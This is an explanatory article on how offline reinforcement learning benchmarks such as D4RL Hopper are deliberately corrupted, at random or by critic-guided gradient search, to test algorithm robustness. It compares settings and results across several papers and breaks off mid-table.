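# Random and adversarial corruption protocols for testing the robustness of offline reinforcement learning

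## What does it mean to corrupt an offline reinforcement learning dataset?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Ordinarily the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behavior. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "offline reinforcement learning" for algorithms that learn from previously collected data and gather no more while they learn. They see uses for these algorithms in healthcare, education and robotics. In such fields, letting an untrained program experiment can be expensive or dangerous, while records of past decisions often exist.

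Records contain errors because sensors drift, people make mistakes, and someone with access to the data may alter it on purpose. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) mention annotators who accidentally or intentionally give high rewards to a language model's harmful responses. To measure the effect of such errors, researchers damage a known part of a clean benchmark dataset and see how much worse an agent trained on it performs. "Corruption" in this literature usually means that deliberate damage.

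### Transitions, policies and critics

An offline dataset is a list of transitions. Each transition records one step in four components: the state s the agent was in, the action a it took, the reward r it received, and the next state s′. Papers on corruption often call s the "observation" and s′ the "dynamics", since a wrong s′ gives a false record of how the environment responded to the action.

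Hopper, a simulated robot used in nearly every experiment on this subject, is a convenient example. According to the documentation of Gym, a library of simulated tasks, it is a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot, and the agent moves it by setting a torque between −1 and 1 on each of three hinges. The state is a list of 11 numbers, the first two of which are the torso's height (1.25 metres at the start) and angle, according to lamour-rl's *MuJoCo Hopper Environment Documentation*. TensorFlow's copy of the D4RL Hopper data accordingly stores 11 numbers for the observation, three for the action and one for the reward at each step.

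Under the Farama Foundation's default settings for the task, the reward at each step is 1 point if the robot is healthy (roughly, upright), plus its forward speed, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the torso drops to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians.

In an invented but plausible transition, the torso is 1.3 metres up and nearly vertical (s), the agent applies torques of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6 (a), and the robot moves forward at 2 metres per second. The reward (r) is 1 + 2 − 0.001 × 0.56, or just under 3. Another 11 numbers describe the robot's posture a moment later (s′).

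The agent's goal is to learn a policy, π, which is a rule that picks an action for each state. A good policy earns a large total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, the value Yang and colleagues use, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Many algorithms learn a policy with the help of a critic. This is a function Q(s, a), normally a neural network, that estimates the discounted future reward after taking action a in state s. A companion function V(s) estimates the same thing for the state alone. The dataset doesn't contain the right answers for Q, because each record holds only one step's reward. Training therefore builds a target out of that reward and the critic's own estimate of what follows:

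target = r + γV(s′)

and then adjusts Q(s, a) to reduce the squared difference between the two. If V(s′) is 250 in the Hopper example, the target is 3 + 0.99 × 250 = 250.5. An estimate of 240 would move up a little.

The target contains an estimate of the value of s′. That estimate affects the value of s, which affects the target for the step before, and so on back through the episode. A reward late in an episode can therefore influence choices made early in it, and one bad estimate can spread in the same way.

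### Why fixed data calls for caution

Because the critic is a neural network, it returns a value estimate for any action, including torques that nobody ever tried in that posture. Some of these extrapolated estimates are too high, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to choose those actions. An online agent would then try the torques, fall over, and get a low reward that corrects the critic. An offline agent can't try them, so the error goes uncorrected and enters the targets for earlier steps.

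Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, trained soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, on a fixed set of a million transitions from a partly trained HalfCheetah robot. It scored −4.3 on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. On the same data, copying the recorded actions scored 36.1, and conservative Q-learning, an algorithm designed to be cautious, scored 44.4.

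The two broad remedies are to keep the policy close to the actions in the data and to lower the critic's values for actions the data does not contain. Implicit Q-learning, which is important in later experiments, takes the first approach. It trains V(s) only on recorded actions and gives more weight to cases where Q(s, a) is above V(s) than to cases where it is below (0.7 against 0.3 in Yang and colleagues' runs), so V(s) moves towards the values of the better recorded actions. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving an action more weight the further its Q exceeds V.

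A cautious algorithm that stays close to the data will also stay close to any errors in it, which is why Yang and colleagues expected corruption to be a problem for offline learning in particular.

### The D4RL datasets and the normalised score

Nearly all the experiments start from Fu and colleagues' D4RL benchmark. Each task pairs a fixed training dataset with a simulator for testing. The locomotion tasks use three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, a flat running figure.

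Each robot has several datasets, which differ in which agents produced the data. To make the "medium" dataset, Fu and colleagues trained an agent online with soft actor-critic, stopped early, and recorded a million steps from the partially trained agent. The "medium-replay" dataset holds everything the agent experienced until it reached that level, including its early falls. "Medium-expert" mixes expert and suboptimal data in equal amounts. Medium-replay was by far the smallest in the first release, with 200,920 transitions for Hopper and about 101,000 for each of the other robots, compared with two million for medium-expert. Corruption studies generally use a later version, v2, which fixed Hopper's performance according to the D4RL release notes.

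Yang and colleagues chose medium-replay data for their main results because they argue that data from an agent still in training better represents real conditions. That is reasonable, but each dataset still records only one simulated agent learning one task.

Raw returns differ a lot between robots, so D4RL rescales them:

normalised score = 100 × (score − random policy's score) / (expert's score − random policy's score)

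Here "score" means the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode. BEAR, an early offline algorithm, scored 1,076.8 on Hopper medium-replay, while the expert scored 3,234.3. The published raw and normalised figures imply a score of about −20 for random actions. BEAR's normalised score is therefore 100 × (1,076.8 + 20) / (3,234.3 + 20) = 33.7, or about a third of the way from random to expert performance. Normalised scores can exceed 100 because the expert is a soft actor-critic agent whose score is not the maximum possible. For example, copying the Hopper medium-expert data got 111.9.

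Scores are comparable only when they are normalized against the same reference agents. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) still describes D4RL as the default offline benchmark, but D4RL depends on software that is no longer maintained, and the Minari library offers new locomotion datasets that run on current versions. The experts in the new datasets are stronger by a factor of 1.34 on HalfCheetah and 1.49 on Walker2d. A HalfCheetah policy that scores 100 on D4RL would therefore score around 75 on Minari, so scores from the two shouldn't be reported in the same table.

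### What a wrong s, a, r or s′ does

The correct target for the Hopper transition, 250.5, is computed using the reward and the next state. The critic learns to predict this target from the state and action.

Suppose first that the reward is wrong. Flipping its sign, from 3 to −3, lowers the target to 244.5. Replacing it with −20 lowers the target to 227.5, an error of 23. The critic then undervalues a good set of torques, and the policy becomes less likely to use them.

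A wrong next state can change the target much more. Suppose the altered s′ describes a posture close to falling, or one the robot could never take, and the critic values it at 100 instead of 250. The target is now 3 + 99 = 102, which is off by 148.5. Under a squared error, a record's pull on the critic is proportional to the size of its error, so if the critic's estimate was about right before, this record pulls more than six times as hard as the one with a reward of −20.

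Yang and colleagues found this pattern when they trained implicit Q-learning on Hopper data. Corrupted rewards changed the distribution of the algorithm's targets little, but corrupted next states gave it heavy tails, meaning that a small share of targets lay extremely far from the rest. Under random corruption, the algorithm scored 69.7 on Hopper with corrupted rewards and 1.3 with corrupted next states. Heavier tails generally went with lower returns, and replacing the squared error with a loss that grows more slowly for large errors helped considerably, so the tails look like a cause of the low returns.

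When the recorded action is wrong, the target stays correct, but the critic learns it as the value of torques that the robot never applied. The error also affects the policy directly, since any algorithm that imitates the data will learn to reproduce the false torques.

Corrupting the state also leaves the target correct, but the recorded posture is wrong. The critic learns 250.5 as the value of a posture the robot was not in, and the policy learns to respond to that posture with torques chosen for the real one. During testing the robot passes through real postures, which differ from the corrupted ones in the training data. Yang and colleagues say this extra mismatch is why their own robust algorithm had the most trouble with corrupted observations.

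Behaviour cloning copies recorded actions without using the reward r or the next state s′, so its Hopper score in Yang and colleagues' tables is 19.5 whether the rewards or the next states are corrupted.

### The basic experiment and its algorithms

The standard procedure is short. Yang and colleagues pick 30% of the transitions in a dataset at random and alter one component in each, either with random noise or with changes computed to mislead a critic trained beforehand on the clean data. They train each algorithm on the result for three million steps. Then they run the learned policy for 10 episodes in the ordinary, undamaged simulator, average the returns, and repeat the whole thing with four random seeds. Since the test environment is clean, any loss of performance comes from what the policy learned. (Disturbing the robot's sensors during the test is a separate line of research.)

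Robustness can be measured by the percentage of its clean score that an algorithm loses or by the score it reaches after training on corrupted data, and the two measures can favour different algorithms. Under random corruption, behaviour cloning lost only 0.4% of its clean score while implicit Q-learning lost 31.2%, but behaviour cloning averaged 23.7 points and implicit Q-learning 43.6. Robustness rankings use the score after corruption, so they put implicit Q-learning ahead.

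These are the algorithms that the comparisons involve:

| Algorithm | Kind | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| BC (behaviour cloning) | imitation | Copies the recorded actions; no critic |
| CQL (conservative Q-learning) | critic | Lowers the values of actions outside the data |
| EDAC | critic | Trains an ensemble of critics and uses a pessimistic estimate |
| MSG | critic | Also a pessimistic ensemble of critics |
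| UWMSG | critic | MSG with less weight on uncertain transitions |
| SQL (sparse Q-learning) | critic and imitation | Imitates recorded actions, weighted by a critic |
| IQL (implicit Q-learning) | critic and imitation | Also imitates with weights from a critic |
| RIQL (Robust IQL) | critic and imitation | IQL adapted to corrupted data |
| TRACER | critic | Learns a distribution of values by Bayesian inference |
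| DT (Decision Transformer) | sequence model | Predicts the next action from the preceding steps; no critic |
| RDT (Robust Decision Transformer) | sequence model | DT adapted to corrupted data |

Sequence models need the data in a different form. Decision Transformer (DT) takes as input a segment of an episode, in order, with each reward replaced by the return-to-go, which is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode. Changing a reward from 3 to −20 therefore lowers the return-to-go by 23 at that step and every earlier step.

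The storage format also determines whether the next state can be corrupted separately. In a list of separate transitions, the s′ of one record and the s of the following record are two copies of the same state, so a researcher can corrupt one and leave the other intact. An episode stored in order has only one copy. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore corrupt only states, actions and rewards, and a corrupted state in their data also serves as the wrong next state for the previous step.

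## How is random corruption generated, and how are its rate, size and target chosen?

Corrupting a dataset at random requires choosing which component to corrupt, in how many transitions, and by how much. Several later studies make these choices by copying the protocol that Yang and colleagues published in October 2023. Its two settings are the corruption rate c, which is the fraction of transitions to alter, and the corruption scale ε, which limits the size of each change. The main results in that paper use c = 0.3 and ε = 1.

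### The formulas

For a state, an action or a next state, Yang and colleagues compute the corrupted version as

x̂ = x + λ · std(x)

Here x is the recorded vector, and std(x) is the standard deviation of each component over the whole dataset. λ is a vector of random multipliers, one per component, each drawn independently and uniformly between −ε and ε.

The formula multiplies by the standard deviations because the state's dimensions have different units. A Hopper state includes a height in metres, angles in radians, and speeds, and a shift of 0.5 would be huge for the torso's height but minor for its forward speed. If the height had a standard deviation of 0.1 metres in the data and the forward speed had one of 0.8 metres per second (invented figures), multipliers of −0.7 and 0.5 would change a height of 1.3 metres to 1.23 and a speed of 2 metres per second to 2.4.

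With ε = 1, each number in a state moves by at most one standard deviation, and by half of one on average. All 11 numbers in a Hopper state move at once, so the typical distance between the true state and the corrupted one, measured in standard deviations, is √(11/3), or about 1.9. This distance grows with the number of entries in the state, so the same ε produces a larger total change for a robot with more joints.

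The multipliers are also independent of one another, while the numbers that describe a real posture are linked. When Hopper bends its leg, its torso comes down. The noise can change the leg's angle without changing the torso's height, so some corrupted states describe postures that the robot could never take, and the critic has to extrapolate their values.

Corrupted actions can fall outside the allowed range. Hopper's torques run from −1 to 1, but the formula does not clip the result. If a torque is 0.6 and that action dimension has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the dataset, the corrupted value can reach 1.1.

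Rewards follow a different rule:

r̂ is a uniform draw between −30ε and 30ε

This rule discards the recorded reward, whereas a corrupted state keeps most of the information in the original. It also does not depend on the spread of rewards in the dataset, so the range is ±30 for every robot when ε = 1.

Adversarial corruption uses the same c and ε but chooses the changes to states and actions by projected gradient descent (repeated small gradient steps, each followed by clipping back into the allowed range) rather than at random.

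### Why rewards get a range of ±30

Yang and colleagues multiply by 30 because they noticed that offline algorithms tend to withstand small random reward changes and fail under large ones. They cite a 2023 paper by Li and colleagues, who found that biases in some datasets protect offline algorithms against wrong rewards.

Small changes to the reward have little effect partly because the reward contributes little to the critic's target. In the Hopper example from the previous section, the reward supplied only 3 of the target's 250.5. Replacing the reward with a random number between −3 and 3 moves the target by 3 on average, or about 1%. With a range of ±30, the average change is about 15, or 6%.

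A second reason is that the harm depends on how widely the corrupted rewards are spread. If the dataset held many copies of this transition, all with a reward of 3, then after corruption at c = 0.3, 70% of the copies would still have a reward of 3 and the others would average zero, so the overall average would be 2.1. Every other reward would also shrink on average by a factor of 0.7, and multiplying all rewards by one positive number doesn't change which policy is best. A critic trained with a squared error learns averages, so with unlimited data this corruption would be harmless. The harm comes from having few records of each situation, because the network then fits individual wrong rewards. Among the imagined copies, the standard deviation of the reward is 1.7 with a range of ±3 and 9.6 with a range of ±30.

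The fixed range produces larger errors relative to the true reward on Hopper than on HalfCheetah. D4RL's Hopper expert earns about 3.2 per step if its episodes last the full 1,000 steps. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a HalfCheetah return of 7,299.9 over 1,000 steps for UWMSG, or about 7.3 per step. The limit of 30 is thus about nine times a good Hopper reward and four times a good HalfCheetah reward. A redrawn reward differs from the true one by 15 to 16 points on average for both robots, which is nearly five times the Hopper reward and about twice the HalfCheetah reward. The ratio is higher still for the many poor steps in medium-replay data, which have lower rewards.

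The ±30 range sets the test's difficulty, and was chosen because algorithms fail at it. That's reasonable for separating strong algorithms from weak ones, but it doesn't show much about how much harm ordinary reward errors do. Many of the false rewards would also be easy to catch. A clean Hopper reward is roughly 1 plus the forward speed, so a reward above 10 would need a speed of more than 9 metres per second. Filtering out every Hopper reward larger than 10 in absolute size would remove two thirds of the redrawn ones.

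### What other studies chose

Ye and colleagues wrote their paper at about the same time as Yang and colleagues, and the two papers share two authors. They corrupt only rewards and next states, which are the components an adversary can change in their theory. Their random rewards already come from the range ±30, although they write this as ε = 30 where the other paper has ε = 1. They set the rate and scale separately for each robot because, they explain, tasks vary in their ability to resist corruption. On HalfCheetah they corrupt 20% of next states by up to 2 standard deviations, and on Hopper and Walker2d only 10% by up to half of one. (They also multiply dataset size, rate and scale into a single total, as a rough stand-in for the corruption budget that theorists use.)

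Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the first Yang and colleagues, introduce TRACER in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* and adopt the earlier group's settings. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) tests a training method that looks for network weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) uses a different design on two tasks from OGBench, a newer collection of offline tasks: moving a cube and steering a four-legged robot through a maze.

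| Study | Components | Rate | Size of random change | Datasets | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | r, s′ | 10–30%, set per task | r: ±30; s′: 0.5 or 2 standard deviations | HalfCheetah medium; Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay | Tasks differ in how much corruption they resist |
| Yang and colleagues | s, a, r, s′ singly; all four mixed | 30%; 0–50% in a sweep; 10% and 20% when mixed | s, a, s′: 1 standard deviation (also 2); r: ±30 (also ±60) | Medium-replay; some medium-expert | For ±30: algorithms withstand small reward changes. For 30% and ε = 1: none |
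| Yang, Wang and colleagues | s, a, r, s′ singly; all four at once | 30%, plus a sweep | As in the row above, with ε = 1 | Medium-replay; CARLA, a driving simulator | Follows the row above and repeats its reason for ±30 |
| *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* | s; mixture of s, a and r | 30% | s: up to ε standard deviations | D4RL | States the 30% without arguing for it |
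| *Drift Q-Learning* | a | 20%, 30%, 40% | Replaced by a uniformly random action | OGBench cube-single and antmaze-large | Picks tasks where the algorithms already do well on clean data |

Two of the choices in the table, the ±30 range and the separate settings for each robot, rest on an argument about damage. Yang and colleagues neither justify the 30% rate and the scale of one standard deviation nor connect them to a measured error rate in real records, and Yang, Wang and colleagues reuse both numbers with no new argument. The software probably helps to keep them in use. In the code that Yang, Zhong and colleagues released, 0.3 and 1.0 are the defaults and each component has its own switch, so anyone who runs another algorithm through it gets the same corruption without having to choose.

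Copying the settings lets researchers compare new results with old ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues apparently reused the earlier paper's single-component results for BC, EDAC, MSG, CQL, IQL and RIQL instead of retraining the six algorithms, since the scores they list match to the last printed digit.

Scores reported under the same name, "random dynamics corruption", can differ greatly depending on the settings. Ye and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both test MSG on the Hopper medium-replay dataset with randomly corrupted next states. Ye and colleagues corrupt 10% of transitions at a scale of half a standard deviation and report a return of 1,552.7, a normalised score of about 48. Yang and colleagues corrupt 30% at a scale of one standard deviation and report a score of 12.4. UWMSG drops from about 66 to 18.7 between the same two papers. The difference in tuning may account for part of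 these gaps.

*Drift Q-Learning* describes its action test as a change to the data collection rule, in which random actions replace a fraction of the collected ones. The wording suggests that the robot carried out these random actions, so that each recorded next state really followed from the recorded action and the dataset simply contains more aimless behavior. If so, the test differs from those in the other studies, where the records are false because the actions were swapped after collection. An algorithm could do well on this data and still fail on data with false records, because a critic can learn something useful from a bad action paired with its true outcome.

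All the D4RL studies in the table pick the damaged transitions uniformly at random, which spreads the damage evenly. With c = 0.3, the chance that 10 consecutive steps are all undamaged is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Real faults often come in clusters. If a sensor failed for three days out of ten, 30% of the records would be wrong, but the other seven days would still contain complete, clean episodes. None of these protocols tests clustered damage, which could favour different algorithms, particularly sequence models, which read several steps at a time.

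### Varying the rate

To test the effect of the corruption rate, Yang and colleagues trained each algorithm on data from one robot, Walker2d, randomly corrupting one component at a time at rates from 0 to 0.5. RIQL was the most robust overall, and its advantage was clearest when rewards or next states were corrupted.

EDAC and MSG were highly sensitive to corrupted states, rewards or next states even at a rate of 0.1. At the default rate of 0.3, EDAC's Walker2d scores for those three components are −0.2, 4.3 and −0.1, at best barely better than random actions. A test at 0.3 therefore shows only that EDAC's limit for these components is below 0.3, and lower rates are needed to find it. EDAC still scores 83.2 with 30% of actions corrupted, because its policy follows the critic and doesn't need to imitate recorded actions.

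Ye and colleagues' results support the finding for EDAC but complicate it for MSG. With 10% of Walker2d's next states corrupted by at most half a standard deviation, EDAC's return was −3.6, so it collapsed even at half the scale. MSG's return was 2,122.8, close to the 2,278.9 of UWMSG, which was designed to withstand this kind of corruption. MSG's weakness at a rate of 0.1 may appear only when the individual changes are large enough, although the difference could also come from the two papers' separate tuning.

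Yang, Wang and colleagues varied both c and ε in a broader sweep, with all four components corrupted. They report that TRACER's scores fell slightly as the corruption grew and that it improved on the other algorithms by 33.6% on average. Neither sweep shows that 30% is a special value, such as a point where most algorithms begin to fail.

At a given corruption rate, the number of clean transitions left depends on the size of the dataset. The totals published by Ye and colleagues imply about 302,000 transitions for Walker2d medium-replay, 402,000 for Hopper medium-replay and a million for HalfCheetah medium. Corrupting 30% of each would leave about 211,000, 281,000 and 700,000 clean transitions. An algorithm that ignored all the corrupted records would have more than three times as much clean data to learn from in HalfCheetah medium as in Walker2d medium-replay.

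### Varying the scale

Yang and colleagues repeated their random corruption experiments on Hopper and Walker2d with ε = 2, which allows changes of up to two standard deviations and redraws rewards from the range −60 to 60. The table gives average normalised scores over the same eight combinations of robot and component. The averages for ε = 1 are calculated from the scores in their main results.

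| Algorithm | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 17.9 | 16.8 |
| EDAC | 24.1 | 15.0 |
| MSG | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| CQL | 41.9 | 22.2 |
| SQL | 35.1 | 25.9 |
| IQL | 47.6 | 46.6 |
| RIQL | 70.5 | 71.6 |

CQL lost nearly half its score, while the scores of IQL and RIQL hardly changed. Most of CQL's loss came from corrupted actions, which lowered its score from 62.7 to 15.4 on Walker2d and from 69.8 to 19.2 on Hopper. Corrupted actions also lowered EDAC's score from 100.8 to 31.9 on Hopper. IQL lost less than two points on either robot.

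One likely explanation is that the tested version of IQL trains its policy to reduce the squared distance between its own actions and the recorded ones. That pulls the policy towards an average of the recorded actions, in which noise that is as often positive as negative tends to cancel out. This can't be the whole explanation, because SQL also imitates recorded actions and its Hopper score dropped from 73.4 to 38.8.

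Larger noise sometimes did less harm. When states were corrupted, IQL's Hopper score rose from 52.0 to 69.7 as ε doubled, and RIQL's Walker2d score rose from 28.4 to 50.3. Part of this may be luck, because scores vary a lot between training runs (the margin on IQL's 52.0 is ±16.6). The effect could also be real, because a slightly wrong state looks like another ordinary posture, and the policy learns the wrong torques for that posture. A state that is wrong by two standard deviations in several numbers may be so far from anything the robot meets in the test that what the policy learns from it doesn't matter. CQL's Hopper score with corrupted states instead fell from 42.8 to 29.2.

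The appropriate scale also depends on the task. On the AntMaze navigation tasks, Yang and colleagues found the algorithms more sensitive to noise and cut the scale for states and next states to 0.3.

### Mixed corruption

A real dataset is unlikely to have errors in only one component. For mixed corruption, Yang and colleagues draw a fraction c of the transitions and corrupt their states, then repeat this with a new draw of the same size for actions, rewards and next states in turn. Because c applies to each draw separately, the share of transitions with at least one error is much larger than c.

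A transition stays clean only if none of the four draws selects it. At c = 0.3 this has probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so corruption affects 76% of transitions. About 41% have one corrupted component, 26% have two, and 8% have three or four.

The share of intact data is different again for parts of an algorithm that use only some elements of a transition. The critic's target depends on the reward and the next state, which are both intact in 0.7² = 49% of transitions. The policy learns from state-action pairs, which are also intact in 49%. A critic can therefore be trained on a transition where only one of the state and the target is correct.

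| Rate in each draw | One component | Three components mixed | Four components mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 27% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 49% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 66% | 76% |

The percentages are the share of transitions with at least one error. A mixture at a rate of 0.1 affects slightly more transitions than single-component corruption at 0.3. The three-component column applies to the mixture in the sharpness-aware minimisation study, which leaves out next states, the component whose corruption did the most harm to IQL. At a rate of 0.3, this mixture affects 66% of transitions.

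Yang and colleagues ran their mixed experiments at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, lower than the 0.3 of their main results. SQL performed reasonably well at 0.1 but failed at 0.2, which fits the increase from 34% to 59% in the table. CQL nearly matched IQL in these tests, while EDAC and MSG still performed poorly.

Yang, Wang and colleagues kept the rate at 0.3 when they corrupted all four components, and the scores were much lower than for single components. Averaged over the three robots, RIQL scored 23.3 with all four randomly corrupted and 60.0 with one, while TRACER scored 28.5 and 61.1. The paper defines simultaneous corruption as random or adversarial corruption present in all four elements of the dataset, but this doesn't specify whether each component has its own random draw of transitions. With four separate draws, 76% of the transitions contain an error. If a single draw selects the transitions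 and all four components change in each, only 30% contain an error, but those records are almost worthless and the other 70% are clean. The second version would probably be easier for an algorithm such as TRACER, which tries to identify corrupted records and give them less weight. A paper that reports results for simultaneous corruption needs to state which version it used.

### Transition storage and trajectory storage

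The meaning of the 30% label also depends on how the data are stored. Yang and colleagues store the data as separate transitions and corrupt the two copies of each state independently, so altering 30% of the states puts an error in exactly 30% of the transitions and leaves every next state correct.

When a dataset stores whole episodes in order, one corrupted state damages two transitions. A transition is clean only if the states at both ends are clean, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Corrupting 30% of the states therefore touches 51% of the transitions:

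- In 21% of transitions, only the starting state is wrong.
- In another 21%, only the next state is wrong.
- In 9%, both are wrong.

Under trajectory storage, corrupting about 16% of the states is enough to touch 30% of the transitions, since almost every state belongs to two transitions and 1 − 0.84² is about 0.3. The first and last states of an episode belong to only one transition each, but this hardly matters in a 1,000-step episode.

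The same calculation applies to mixtures. If Xu and colleagues independently corrupted 30% of the states, actions and rewards in their ordered episodes, 76% of transitions (1 − 0.7⁴) would contain an error, because a clean transition needs two clean states, a clean action and a clean reward. A four-component mixture on separate transitions would give the same share, although Xu and colleagues list only three components.

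This affects a comparison in Yang and colleagues' own results. They tested Decision Transformer alongside algorithms that learn from separate transitions, and they point out that corrupted observations and corrupted dynamics are identical for it. Its scores are therefore the same under both for each robot, for example 65.2 on Hopper, where IQL scored 52.0 with corrupted observations and 1.3 with corrupted dynamics. The two dynamics scores are not directly comparable because the algorithms faced different problems. IQL had correct states but false next states, which went straight into its critic's targets, whereas Decision Transformer had false states among its inputs and has no critic.

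A sequence model also uses each corrupted state as input for several predictions. In a 20-step segment with 30% of the states corrupted, six are wrong on average, and the chance that all 20 are right is less than 0.1%. Yet Yang and colleagues think using history helps the algorithm when observations are corrupted, since it doesn't have to rely on a single state. The share of inputs that contain an error is a poor guide to damage when the correct part of an input can make up for the rest.

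Reward corruption spreads further still, through the return-to-go. In a 1,000-step Hopper episode with a reward of 3 per step, the return-to-go at the first step is 3,000. Random corruption at c = 0.3 would reduce it to about 2,100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 300. Nearly all the returns-to-go would be wrong, but the errors would be fairly regular because hundreds of random rewards partly cancel one another.

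Yang and colleagues corrupt separate transitions so that they can measure how vulnerable each component is on its own, and to fit theoretical work that allows arbitrary changes to the four-part record. They also argue that data can go wrong at any stage, including storage, transmission and processing. Programs that train a critic usually load four-part records into memory, where a fault or an intruder could change one part without changing the others. They leave datasets that don't explicitly save next states to future work.

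Their reasons are good for studying each component's weaknesses but less convincing for modeling faulty sensors, one of the problems the paper sets out to address. A sensor that misreads the robot's posture produces one wrong reading, which becomes both the next state of one transition and the state of the following one. Storing the data as trajectories reproduces this automatically.

Even trajectory storage doesn't capture how the agent collecting the data might have acted on the wrong reading, which it would also have seen. Ye and colleagues allow for such effects in their theory, where an adversary alters rewards and next states during collection and each change influences the rest of the episode. In their experiments, however, they corrupt finished datasets, so the recorded actions come from an agent that saw the correct readings.

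## How does adversarial corruption use a learned critic?

Random noise is about as likely to make a record look better as worse. Adversarial corruption uses the same c and ε but replaces the random multipliers with ones chosen to lower a critic's estimate. This critic is trained separately on the clean data, before any algorithm under test uses the dataset.

### The search for a low value

For states, actions and next states, the procedure of Yang and colleagues has five steps:

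1. Train EDAC, the algorithm with an ensemble of critics, on the clean dataset. This produces a set of critics and a policy π. The attack critic Q is the average of the critics' estimates.
2. Draw c·N of the dataset's N transitions at random. Hopper medium-replay has about 402,000, so a rate of 0.3 selects about 120,600.
3. For each selected transition, set up a vector z with one entry per dimension of the component, every entry between −ε and ε. The corrupted value is x + z · std(x), which is the random formula with z in place of λ.
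4. Calculate how Q changes with each entry of z, move z by a step of size 0.01 in the direction that lowers Q, and clip any entry that has left the range from −ε to ε. Do this 100 times.
5. Put the result in the dataset in place of the recorded value.

Steps 3 and 4 are projected gradient descent. The projection clips the corrupted value so that each dimension stays within ε standard deviations of its recorded value.

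The transitions to corrupt are still chosen at random. The search finds a harmful change for each one but doesn't select the transitions where a change would do the most harm.

EDAC is a reasonable choice here because it learns from clean data, on which it does well, although it collapses when its training data contains errors. In training, EDAC cautiously uses the lowest estimate in the ensemble, while the attack uses the average. Averaging probably makes the search less likely to follow the quirks of a single network.

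For Hopper, the search needs about 12 million gradients (120,600 × 100), although a graphics card can compute many at once. Yang and colleagues' released code saves the corrupted data and loads it for later training, so every algorithm in a comparison can train on the same data.

### What the search minimises

| Component | Corrupted value |
|---|---|
| Observation | the ŝ in the box with the lowest Q(ŝ, a) |
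| Action | the â in the box with the lowest Q(s, â) |
| Dynamics | the ŝ′ in the box with the lowest Q(ŝ′, π(ŝ′)) |
| Reward | r̂ = −ε · r, with no search |

A record doesn't contain the action that followed the next state, so the dynamics formula uses EDAC's policy to choose one. Q(ŝ′, π(ŝ′)) then estimates the value of the altered next state, as V(s′) does for the next state in the learner's target.

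All three searches lower the same critic's estimate, but they distort the learner's estimates in opposite directions. The Hopper transition from the first section has a target of 250.5. Suppose each search lowers the attack critic's estimate from about 250 to 150. If the search changes the next state, and the learner's own critic also values the altered posture at about 150, the learner's target drops to 3 + 0.99 × 150 = 151.5. The learner then undervalues a good set of torques by 99 points.

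If the search changed the state or the action, the reward and next state are still correct, so the target is still 250.5. The learner fits this target to a state-action pair that should be valued at about 150, and therefore overvalues the pair by about 100 points. Imitation weighted by a critic, as in implicit Q-learning, makes this worse, because the corrupted record raises Q for torques with low values under the attack critic.

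### Flipped rewards

The reward attack needs no gradient, because lowering a reward is trivial. With ε = 1, the formula reverses the reward's sign, so a reward of 3 becomes −3, and a reward of −1 for lurching backward becomes 1. With ε = 2, it also doubles the magnitude.

An ε close to zero hardly changes a state but makes a reward nearly zero, because ε limits the distance from the true value for every component except the reward.

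The flipped rewards are also closer to the true ones than random rewards are, at least for Hopper. Flipping a reward of 3 creates an error of 6, while a random draw from the ±30 range misses by about 15 on average. What distinguishes the flip is that it is systematic. If the dataset held many copies of one transition with reward r, their average after corruption would be

(1 − c) · r + c · (−ε · r) = r · (1 − c(1 + ε))

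For c = 0.3 and ε = 1, the average reward is 0.4r. As with random rewards, this uniform shrinkage would not by itself change which policy is best. The factor multiplying r reaches zero at c = 1/(1 + ε), which is 50% for ε = 1 and 33% for ε = 2. Above that rate the averages change sign, and a critic that learned them perfectly would rank the worst behavior highest.

Below that rate, the difficulty depends on the spread of the rewards, and flipping spreads them less than drawing them at random. Among the imagined copies of the Hopper transition, flipping at c = 0.3 gives the reward a standard deviation of about 2.7, compared with 9.6 for random rewards. The label "adversarial" therefore doesn't reliably indicate how hard the reward test is.

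### An example with one dimension

Suppose an action has a single dimension and the attack critic is

Q(a) = −(a − 0.5)²

so that the best action is 0.5. The recorded action is 0.3, the standard deviation of actions in the dataset is 0.4, and ε = 1. The box runs from 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

The recorded action has a value of −(0.2)² = −0.04. Uniform noise is equally likely to put the action anywhere in the box, so the average value is −(0.2² + 0.8²/12), or about −0.093, where the second term is the variance of a uniform draw from a range 0.8 wide. The lowest value in the box is at the left edge, where Q(−0.1) = −(0.6)² = −0.36.

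A search that starts from the recorded action of 0.3 (z = 0) finds this edge. The critic's estimate increases with the action at that point, so the search lowers the action. If each step changes z by 0.01, z reaches −1 after 100 steps, where the action is −0.1.

A search that starts at 0.6 (z = 0.75) is on the other side of the peak, where the estimate falls to the right, so it moves right and stops at 0.7, the wrong edge. The critic's estimate there is −0.04, the same as for the recorded action, even though the search has changed the action by a full standard deviation.

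| Change | Resulting action | Value |
|---|---|---|
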